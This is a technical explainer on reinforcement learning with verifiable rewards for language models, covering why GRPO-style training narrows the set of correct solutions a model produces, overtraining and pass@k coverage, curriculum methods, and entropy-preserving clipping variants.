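where β is the size of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. The reward multiplies A and B by the same factor again. With β = 0.04, the value in the paper that introduced GRPO, a correct answer gets a factor of e^25, about 72 billion. C practically disappears, and A and B end up at 0.75 and 0.25.

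GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that when two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio between their probabilities under the reference model. This holds for every value of β, the weight on the KL penalty, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the optimal policy favor the rarer answer any more. If the base model is a million times as likely to give A as B, a perfectly trained model will be too.

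This is also what the paper's title means for equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all its high-reward answers have high probability, so they count a lopsided split as a failure even when the model inherited it from the base model. By that standard, the filtered model may have collapsed even though it kept all of the base model's correct solutions.

Their analysis also covers slightly unequal rewards. If two answers have the same reference probability but their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other when β = 0.001, and 12 times as likely when β = 0.04. A small bonus for brevity or formatting could therefore determine which correct solutions the model keeps producing. In the three-answer model with β = 0.04, an extra reward of 0.044 for B would make it as likely as A. GX-Chen and colleagues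 build a training method on this idea.

### The optimum and the route to it

These results about the penalty describe where training ends if it runs to completion. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove that if REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, converges with a KL penalty, it reaches the same end point, where the correct answers keep their initial proportions. They point out that this kind of training therefore can't restore variety the model lost earlier, for example during supervised training on written solutions.

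At the optimum, the ratio of A's probability to B's is 3, but it can move far from 3 before the policy gets there. Suppose gradient ascent has brought the probabilities to 0.80 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.10 for wrong answers, so the ratio has grown from 3 to 8. Without a penalty, the next step of size 1 adds 0.070 to the logarithm of the ratio. With β = 0.04, it still adds 0.056, so at this stage the penalty only slows the ratio's movement away from 3. The penalty outweighs the reward's effect on the ratio later, when wrong answers have become rare and the reward's gradient is smaller.

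In practice, GRPO also departs from the theory by estimating the divergence from sampled tokens and adding the estimate directly to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives a biased gradient, because it leaves out how a change in the policy changes which rollouts the model samples. The usual GRPO penalty was stable in the paper's training runs, but it does not optimise the textbook objective. This may matter little for the split between A and B. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO may in effect penalise the divergence in the opposite direction, and they find that the optimum for that penalty also preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers.

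Without a KL penalty, as in Lochab and colleagues' runs, the relevant question is how far plain gradient ascent goes.

### How fast the lead grows

Sinha and colleagues argue that growth is exponential because a likelier answer gets larger updates, which make it likelier still, "even if the advantage stays constant". But with rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer's advantage is 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so it shrinks as training succeeds. It falls from 0.6 at a success rate of 40% to 0.01 at 99%.

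For the three-answer model, the equations for very small steps have an exact solution. Starting from 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the policy passes through these points:

| Success probability | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Training time, in steps of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.300 | 0.100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.575 | 0.125 | 4.6 | about 3 |
| 90% | 0.800 | 0.100 | 8.0 | about 9 |
| 99% | 0.950 | 0.040 | 24 | about 60 |
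| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74 | about 500 |

B becomes more likely until the model is right about 70% of the time, then falls back to its starting probability by 90%. After that, each tenfold cut in the failure rate roughly triples A's lead but takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The lead therefore grows roughly with the square root of training time, far more slowly than exponential growth.

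The other half of the claim holds up better. The ratio has no upper limit, so collapse is inevitable in this model if training continues forever. In a finite run, the damage depends on how close training brings the success rate on the problem to 100%. B is as likely as it was at the start if the run stops at 90%, but about an eighth as likely if it continues to 99.9%.

Lochab and colleagues also say that the divergence accelerates. Their formula for the expected change in the log ratio is

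η × A⁺ × K × (p_A − p_B)

where η is the learning rate, K the number of rollouts in the group and A⁺ the advantage of a correct rollout. They treat A⁺ as given, so the change grows as the gap between A and B widens. But GRPO's advantage for a correct rollout shrinks as the success rate rises: in a large group it is about 1.22 at 40%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. In the three-answer model this shrinkage eventually outweighs the widening gap.

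GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the policy collapse in fewer training steps. This doesn't change the path the policy follows, because it multiplies the changes in all three logits by the same number. With exact gradients and very small steps, a GRPO policy that reaches 99% on this problem would also have a ratio of 24.

Under exact gradients, a nearly even split changes slowly. If A and B start at 51% and 49% of the correct total, with p again starting at 40%, they have only reached 55% and 45% by the time the success rate is 99%. If a nearly even split collapses quickly, something other than the exact gradient must be causing it.

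### What sampling adds

Real training samples a small group of rollouts instead of using exact probabilities. Using B's probability as p in the pass@k formula, B has a 57% chance of appearing in a group of eight when its probability is 0.10, an 8% chance at 0.01 and less than 1% at 0.001. Lochab and colleagues conclude that an answer can't recover once its probability is well below one over the group size, because it is seldom sampled and so seldom reinforced.

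They also say that an answer missing from the group loses probability when softmax rescales the weights, but that depends on the rest of the group. If three A's and five C's are drawn from the starting policy, a step of size 1 with GRPO's advantages averaged over the group raises the logit of A by 0.48 and lowers that of C by 0.48. B rises slightly, from 0.100 to 0.105, because C loses more weight than A gains. If instead seven A's and one C are drawn from a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the same kind of step lowers B from 0.150 to 0.122. Being missing from the group therefore lowers B's probability once A dominates, but may not on a problem that the model still mostly gets wrong.

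Falling below the threshold isn't necessarily permanent either. An answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up in about one in every 125 groups of eight, and it then gets the same advantage as any other correct answer in the group. But if the run returns to the problem only 20 times, there is an 85% chance that the answer never appears.

Very rare answers would be hard to reinforce even without sampling. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs that start from the same policy and whose rewards differ only on a set of improbable answers. It proves that for any fixed length of training, the two policies stay close if the set is improbable enough, even with exact gradients. The factor p_i again makes an improbable answer's own contribution to the update tiny, so whether the verifier marks it right or wrong hardly affects the result. The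 guarantee weakens quickly, since the required improbability grows exponentially with training time.

Sampling does add noise. Suppose A and B are equally likely and a group contains eight correct rollouts among some wrong ones. The chance that the correct rollouts split four and four is 27%. Otherwise, one answer gets a larger total push and becomes more likely to lead in the next group too.

Lochab and colleagues tested this with a softmax policy over a small set of outputs, three of them correct, which let them track every output's probability throughout training. When one correct output started out more likely than the other two, it appeared more often in the sampled groups and received larger updates, so its lead grew until it had most of the probability. When all three started out equally likely, GRPO still collapsed onto one of them at random.

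Sinha and colleagues report a similar result on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even though training included an entropy bonus to encourage variety. This supports their observation that collapse can happen without a difference in reward. But training used sampled groups, so the collapse could have come from sampling noise rather than the cause they propose.

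Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws balls at random and adds more of whichever colours come up. The comparison captures the lasting effect of early luck, but it understates the problem because in the standard urn the shares settle at random values and every colour keeps some share. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, any final share is equally likely.

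Dang and colleagues prove the stronger result for softmax policies. They consider a policy that chooses among any number of equally good answers and one bad one, and is trained by REINFORCE or a simplified GRPO with no KL penalty. If the step size is small enough, the policy converges to a single good answer with probability 1, even if the good answers start out equally likely.

Their theorem gives no rate, however, and GRPO could take a very long time to reach the outcome it predicts. A group with no wrong answers produces no update, and at a success rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight have none. By contrast, the version of REINFORCE that Dang and colleagues study reinforces every correct rollout whether or not the others were also correct, so chance keeps shifting probability between the correct answers even after the wrong one has disappeared.

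### Solutions that the verifier never saw

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, which works even with a KL penalty and perfect optimisation. The paper assumes that training samples solutions from the base model once and gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones it finds. Every other solution gets 0, including correct ones that weren't sampled. Training then finds the exact optimum for these estimated rewards.

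They identify two biases. The first, *selection bias*, is that likelier correct solutions are more likely to be found and reinforced. In a sample of eight from the starting policy, A has a 94% chance of appearing and B has a 57% chance. With β = 1, B's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.161 if both appear and falls to 0.066 if only A does. With β = 0.04, it ends up at 0.25 if both appear and at practically zero if only A does.

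*Reinforcement bias* means that likelier correct solutions gain more probability. When both are found and β is 1, A gains 0.183 and B gains 0.061. A gains three times as much because it started three times as likely, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1. Gai and colleagues say that reinforcement bias sharpens the distribution, but in their model only selection bias changes each correct answer's share of their combined probability.

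Their model also makes selection bias stronger than in GRPO. GRPO draws a new group each time it returns to a problem, so a solution missing from one group can appear in a later one. The bias should matter most when a run visits each problem only a few times and takes large steps.

Equal rewards for both correct answers, softmax gradients and sampling noise together best explain these results. The gradients push harder towards the likelier correct answer, and noise can determine which one that is. This is close to Lochab and colleagues' account, except that here the push weakens as the success rate rises. The Sinha group's stronger claim, that the objective is enough to cause collapse, fails because mirror ascent maximises the same objective but preserves the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

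### What a table of three answers leaves out

A table gives every answer its own logit, which training can change without directly affecting the others. In a neural network, the logits of all answers depend on the same parameters. Shang and colleagues study a model between the two, in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum of numerical features that describe the answer. An answer's logit then changes in response to its own reward and the rewards of other answers with similar features.

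Shared features can protect B or hurt it. Suppose each answer's feature vector has length 1, and the overlap between two answers is the inner product of their vectors. If A and B overlap by 0.5 and C is unrelated to both, the first training step raises the ratio of A to B from 3 to 3.19, instead of 3.38 in the table model, because B also benefits when A is rewarded. If B instead overlaps with C by 0.8 and A is unrelated to both, B's probability falls from 0.100 to 0.093 in that step because B resembles a common mistake, even though B is correct and most of the policy's attempts are still wrong.

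The table also represents each way of solving the problem as a single option. A real solution may be thousands of tokens long, and the model will hardly ever write the same one twice. Lochab and colleagues address this by having each option in their theory stand for a cluster of solutions that use the same reasoning strategy. This is sensible, but a network has no fixed list of clusters. When training reinforces one algebraic solution, how much this helps the others depends on the features they share.

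The most important thing this model leaves out is other problems. With exact gradients, the success probability in the table rises at every step, so pass@k rises too, even while B disappears. Lochab and colleagues say their mechanism explains why RLVR improves pass@1 at the expense of pass@k, but it can't explain that tradeoff within a single problem.

Training on one problem could lower pass@10 on another. Suppose algebra and diagrams both work on the training problem, but on a second problem diagrams always work and algebra never does. Suppose also that the model chooses between the two methods in the same proportions on both problems. Diagrams account for 25% of correct answers on the training problem at the start, but only 4% by the time the success rate there reaches 99%. Pass@10 on the second problem then falls from 94% to 34%.

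## Which problems are lost and which are gained during training

If training on one problem can make a model worse at another, average scores hide many of the gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracks individual problems through a training run and attributes the losses to overtraining, in which most updates go to problems the model can already solve within a few hundred attempts. These updates can't increase coverage, but they can still narrow the policy.

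The run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on MATH's roughly 7,500 training problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. It used a form of REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. Unlike GRPO, this algorithm doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so a group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong still changes the model.

### One success in eight

Suppose one of the eight rollouts is correct. If p is 1/8, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is less than 1 by about 10^−15. A small increase in p raises pass@k by that increase times

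k(1 − p)^(k−1)

A small increase in a problem's pass@1, p, raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is 0 and about 4 × 10^−13 when p is 1/8. More training on a problem with p = 1/8 can still raise its pass@1, but its pass@256 is already almost 1, so further updates can sharpen the policy on that problem but barely increase coverage.

One success is weak evidence about p, and the true value could be well below 1/8, but allowing for this changes little. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 would be 99.9% after one success in eight and 96.6% after none. An all-wrong group is therefore weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. According to the paper's appendix, a problem with a pass@256 of 99% still produces an all-wrong group of eight 87% of the time.

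During the run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Stronger models may already solve most problems when training starts. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempted each problem in a large maths collection eight times. Its attempts were all right or all wrong on about 88% of the problems, and all wrong on only 6.3%.

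The effect on coverage is visible in the average scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 26% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs produced nearly all the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The last 15 added 0.4 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6, which is hard to justify unless the extra accuracy matters a great deal. Stopping after the first five would have avoided only about half of the loss in pass@256.

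The losses in the table are on problems outside the training set, so the narrowing must spread from the training problems to others, as in the earlier example of algebra and diagrams.

The best evidence for this comes from runs that each updated the model only on problems with a particular number of correct rollouts out of eight (0, 1, 4 or 8). Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both test benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to produce larger declines in pass@256. So training only on problems the model already solved every time could make it worse at others.

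GRPO ignores groups in which every answer is correct, which should protect it from this damage. In the same paper, however, its coverage still fell, with pass@256 dropping from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. Groups with mixed results must therefore cause some of the loss too.

### Gains, losses and luck

A problem counted as solved if at least one of 256 samples was correct. Before training, the model solved 711 of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. After two epochs it solved 70 of the 265 it had failed, but by the end of training it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

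The table groups the final gains by how many of the trained model's samples were correct, and the final losses by how many of the base model's samples were correct.

| Correct samples out of 256 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 38 | 152 |
| 2 or more | 17 | 91 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 32 |

Some problems are certainly lost during training. The paper's interpretation of the gains as new ability is less certain, because a rarely solved problem can go from unsolved to solved by chance alone.

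The paper's noise test starts from a problem with no correct samples before training and c afterwards. If p hasn't changed, each correct sample was equally likely to land in either batch. The chance that they all landed in the later one is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one correct sample, 25% for two and 3% for five. More than half of the 38 final gains rest on a single correct sample.

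The test treats each problem separately, but we should expect a few unlikely results among 976 problems. For any fixed p, the chance of getting no correct samples in the first batch and five or more in the second is below 1%. Chance alone would therefore produce at most about nine such gains and nine such losses on average. This limit is high because it assumes that every problem has the p most likely to produce such a result. The 32 losses far exceed the limit, while the three gains fall below it. A second batch of 256 samples from the untrained model would show how many of the 70 early gains could be due to chance.

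Formatting could also account for some gains. In the tracking, the base model leaves 193 OlympiadBench problems unsolved, but its pass@256 in the paper's main results implies about 145. The main results count a solution as correct if any box in it contains the correct answer, so the tracking may have used a stricter rule. The researchers attribute part of the improvement from short RLVR runs to models learning to format answers as expected.

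Whether a problem counts as gained also depends on how many times the base model was sampled before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

### Learning from a group with no success

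Under GRPO, a group of rollouts that are all wrong provides no learning signal. If instead each wrong rollout receives a reward of −1, without comparison to the rest of the group, the update makes all of the sampled mistakes less likely. The probability they lose shifts to other outputs, and some of it can go to the right answer.

Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.70 to a common mistake, 0.25 to a rarer mistake and 0.05 to the right answer, and all eight rollouts make the common mistake. One gradient step of size 1 lowers the probability of the common mistake to 0.58 and raises that of the rarer mistake to 0.36 and the right answer to 0.059. Most of the freed probability goes to the rarer mistake, though later updates will lower that too once the model starts sampling it. The model is learning by elimination, which is slow when there are many possible mistakes.

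Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, prove a theorem about how a single update redistributes probability, treating each answer as one token. When all the sampled answers are wrong, the update steers the model away from them and raises the scores of all the unsampled answers, correct or not. Raising these scores helps if the probability on unsampled correct answers is concentrated on a few of them, and hurts if the probability on unsampled wrong answers is more concentrated.

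The run restricted to problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 without directly reinforcing a correct solution, because it skipped a problem as soon as a group contained one. I would not call this strong evidence of new reasoning. Moving the model away from its most common mistakes may only have made its attempts more varied, and many of the problems were probably already solvable within 256 attempts.

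*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that some problems with all-wrong groups become solvable after small changes to the policy. Its method, NAPO, uses GRPO for groups with at least one correct rollout. It also learns from all-wrong groups by penalising their rollouts, most heavily where the model was still uncertain and had plausible alternatives.

When a model has no realistic chance of solving a task, more sophisticated scoring may not help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods, including two that estimate the value of intermediate steps, on a task that the base model never solved. The model learned nothing with any of them. When the base model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, it learned to solve the task with all four.

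### Bayesian Boundary Gating

The overtraining paper's own remedy is Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives each problem a weight according to how much an update on it could still raise pass@k. The true p is unknown, so BBG starts by treating all values as equally likely and updates this after seeing m correct rollouts out of n. The weight is the expected value of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which works out as

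u = k × Π (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

With n = 8 and k = 256, almost all the weight goes to problems with no correct rollouts. The main experiments used a less extreme k = 16, which gives relative weights of 67% for problems with no correct rollouts, 23% for one, 7% for two and 2% for three. Problems with four or more correct rollouts get no update. Objectives that reweight hard problems have a similar aim but work through the reward.

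BBG builds on an existing variant of REINFORCE that gives correct rollouts only 0.3 of their usual weight, so that variant is the fairest comparison. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent:

| | Base model | Variant, 20 epochs | Variant, 5 epochs | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
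| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept the base model's coverage and most of the gain in pass@1. It barely extended coverage except on AIME, where the ten-point gain amounts to three problems. All the figures come from a single training run per method.

Skipping every problem with six or more correct rollouts, a much cruder rule than BBG, did nearly as well on two of the benchmarks, with a pass@256 of 77.2% on OlympiadBench and 80.8% on Minerva. Most of BBG's benefit on these benchmarks seems to come from skipping problems the model already solves often, which requires no Bayesian calculation.

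### Prolonged training

Frontier models have solved problems that no person had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991. The same month, Anthropic published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The companies have not fully disclosed how they trained their models, so these results can't be credited to RLVR alone.

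Smaller open models offer more direct evidence. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method from NVIDIA, aims to keep RLVR improving a model for thousands of steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the KL penalty against a fixed reference model eventually outweighs the reward, and training stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser, so the policy can keep changing.

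*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 tasks in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours, with resets when scores fell or levelled off. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in maths and 13.9 in coding, and the average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format, since the starting model kept putting its answers in a box instead of the tags the verifier required.

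These scores don't measure coverage. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL lost more problems than it gained overall, but the differences on individual puzzles were much larger and went in both directions. The researchers corrected for common formatting mistakes before scoring.

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
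| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power functions | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

Graph colouring shows the most impressive gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 29% of the problems and ProRL solved all of them, so most would count as newly solved. If the starting model is given 4,096 attempts, only a tenth would count as newly solved. Either way, training greatly reduces the number of attempts needed, which matters to anyone paying for them. The same training made some problems about family relationships and power functions harder to solve.

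ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps. BroRL, from an overlapping team, continued from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, a group of 16 rollouts has an 8% chance of including a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 92% chance. With roughly the same number of samples, BroRL raised the maths score from 61.7 to 62.6, while continued ProRL reached 62.0. BroRL reached 63.0 after further training. These are small gains in single-attempt accuracy, and they don't show whether coverage grew.

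Controlled experiments show more clearly what RL training can add. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* used an artificial grammar in which researchers could inspect every step.

Reinforcement learning first strengthened individual steps that the base model performed weakly, then combined them into complete procedures. The 2026 paper presents this as going beyond the base model, although the base model could already perform each step to some degree.

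*Select and Improve* (2026) tested what happens when a model lacks a strategy it needs, by teaching some models to reason only forwards and others only backwards. The models trained on problems with two to five steps until they reached about 80% accuracy. Reinforcement learning extended this success to problems with six to nine steps, but accuracy then levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward ones, because each made essentially no progress on problems that needed the other strategy. A model that had learned both strategies could choose between them and kept improving.

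### Curriculum training with a teacher

If rewards can't supply a missing strategy, another model can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combines RLVR with a small number of solutions written by a teacher model. Each of its three rounds has the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems by how many attempts they take.
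2. A teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves only rarely or not at all, and the model learns from them by supervised training.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a selected range of difficulty, with enough solvable problems to produce some correct rollouts.

The teacher's solutions are meant to raise p slightly above zero, after which GRPO can raise it further. When p is small, the chance that a group of G attempts is useful is about G × p, so going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 100 makes useful groups of eight about a hundred times as common.

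Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the curriculum model solved 226. Unsolved cases fell to 350 in total, which implies that about 38 cases the base models had solved were lost. Gains outnumbered losses by roughly six to one, the reverse of the pattern in the overtraining run.

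The counts are not entirely reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper lists 86 problems unsolved by the base model, but its pass@256 scores imply 53. The advantage over ordinary RLVR also varied, and on Qwen3-8B ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks.

The comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning, because it includes no model trained on the teacher's solutions alone. Some of the base models also had suspiciously low scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 17% in 256 attempts. A much smaller distilled model solved 31% on the first attempt when Wu and colleagues tested it with up to 32,768 tokens per solution. The 8B model may have run out of tokens or failed to format its answers correctly. If so, some of the 226 gains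 came from learning to finish a solution in the required form.

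## Falling entropy and the attempts to hold it up

Choosing different training problems can protect coverage, and so can keeping the model's token entropy from falling. A model that is almost certain of every next token writes almost the same solution each time, so it has little chance of finding a new one.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly entropy falls. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and code problems without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

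### The curve linking accuracy to entropy

Within each run, accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It is 2 when two tokens each have a probability of one half, and 1 when the model is certain. Accuracy therefore rises linearly as exp(H) falls, and reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero.

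For example, suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.50. Accuracy is then 23% at an entropy of 1, 34% at 0.5, 39% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. Once entropy falls to 0.1, further training can add only one more percentage point.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to forecast accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Three algorithms followed the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B. The team concluded that RLVR trades entropy for accuracy, and that this trade causes the ceiling others had found, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

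A good forecast doesn't prove that raising accuracy requires losing entropy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many such pairs. A better test is to hold entropy up and see whether accuracy rises further. Cui and colleagues did this and accuracy rose further, but they found no relationship between the entropy level they held and the model's performance. They also say that the curve may not be universal, because runs with other models or with off-policy data have shown different entropy patterns. Since R is accuracy, the predicted ceiling gives no information about coverage.

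### Why likely tokens pull entropy down

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at some point in a solution. The entropy there is 0.613. The table shows the entropy after a small change to the logit of one token.

| | Logit raised by 0.1 | Logit lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token with probability 0.80 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| Token with probability 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.601 |

Reinforcing the likely token makes the distribution more lopsided and lowers entropy, while reinforcing the unlikely token evens it out and raises entropy. Penalising either token has the opposite effect. The threshold between the two cases is a probability of exp(−H), 0.54 here.

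*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the general rule in four steps. It approximates the change in entropy by the slope of entropy with respect to each logit, works out those slopes, inserts the logit changes that gradient ascent makes, and collects the terms. Each logit changes by η × π × A, where η is the step size, π the token's probability and A its advantage. The result is

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

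Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely tokens tend to have higher π × A than unlikely ones. The same factor π let the more likely answer win in the three-answer model.

If only the 0.80 token in the example leads to a correct answer, one step of size 1 lowers entropy from 0.613 to 0.536. If only the 0.05 token leads to a correct answer, the same step raises entropy to 0.630. The rise is much smaller than the fall, even though the rare token has the larger advantage.

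A reasonably good model is right more often when it is confident, so over many problems the falls in entropy outweigh the rises. Cui and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole solution as a single action. The covariance between confidence and correctness was positive throughout and largest early on, when entropy fell fastest. It was also larger on easier problems, which fits the overtraining experiments, where training on problems the model already solved tended to reduce coverage more.

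The rule is only approximate, because it assumes small steps and a separate logit for every token. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the covariance and the change in entropy. It also found that the models whose entropy collapsed most were the worst calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

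The approximation also leaves out the entropy lost through random differences in advantage. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.50, the covariance is zero whatever their advantages are, so the rule predicts no change in entropy. But an even split has the highest possible entropy, so raising the probability of either token lowers it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives the missing term for a related update, the exponential tilt. When advantages are unrelated to probabilities, entropy still falls by about half of η² times the variance of the advantages. GRPO could collapse in this way onto a random one of several equally likely correct outputs.

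### Raising the upper clip

GRPO's clipping rule normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 20% higher than when the model wrote the rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, points out that this restrains only unlikely tokens. The rule applies to a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but never to a token at 0.90, which would have to reach an impossible 1.08. In practice, the tokens that hit the limit had an average probability below 0.2. Reinforcing these tokens would tend to raise entropy.

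The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28%, a change they call *clip-higher*. If a token's probability rose by the maximum in every round of training, it would take 22 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.50 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. This modest speedup can have a large effect on entropy. After 2,000 steps of GRPO in *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), entropy was 0.34 with clip-higher and 0.03 without it.

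The effect on accuracy was smaller. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Clip-higher contributed two points of that, from 36% to 38%, and discarding groups whose rollouts all got the same reward contributed eight. The order of the additions may have affected these figures, but most of the improvement came from changes other than clip-higher.

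### Protecting unlikely tokens from penalties

The lower limit of the clipping rule, by contrast, keeps entropy up because it mostly protects unlikely tokens. Once a penalised token has lost 20% of its probability, the rule stops pushing it down. Lowering a token's logit by 0.25 cuts its probability by 22% if it started at 0.01, which is past the limit, but by only 3% if it started at 0.90. The DAPO team left the lower limit at 20% because they expected a looser one to push unlikely tokens to zero.

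Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* that the two limits have these opposite effects even when rewards are random. The clipping rule alone can therefore lower entropy, without the model learning anything about which answers are right. They also found the same pattern in ordinary RLVR on maths problems.

Another option is to change the weight given to correct and wrong rollouts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* proposes reweighting the tokens with positive advantages. Most tokens a model writes have high probability, so giving less weight to those in correct rollouts should slow the fall in entropy.

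In the overtraining experiments, giving correct rollouts 0.3 of their usual weight prevented more than half of the loss in average pass@256 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, without reducing accuracy.

Cui and colleagues proposed two more selective methods. Both score each token by taking the differences between its log-probability and advantage and their respective batch averages, then multiplying the two differences. A few tokens score far higher than the rest. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. *Clip-Cov* randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the total for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model, and penalises any change in their probabilities.

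Clip-Cov probably works mainly by sparing unlikely tokens from penalties, much as the lower clipping limit does. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3. A token with a probability of 0.01 in one of six wrong rollouts then scores about 2.5. Even a completely certain token in the only correct rollout of eight scores just 0.3 × 2.65 = 0.8, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select it. Methods like Clip-Cov are usually described instead as restraining tokens the model is too confident about, and *What Broke & Why* advises using them to find where the distribution is over-concentrating.

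The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent. The averages weight seven maths benchmarks equally and differ slightly from those in the paper.

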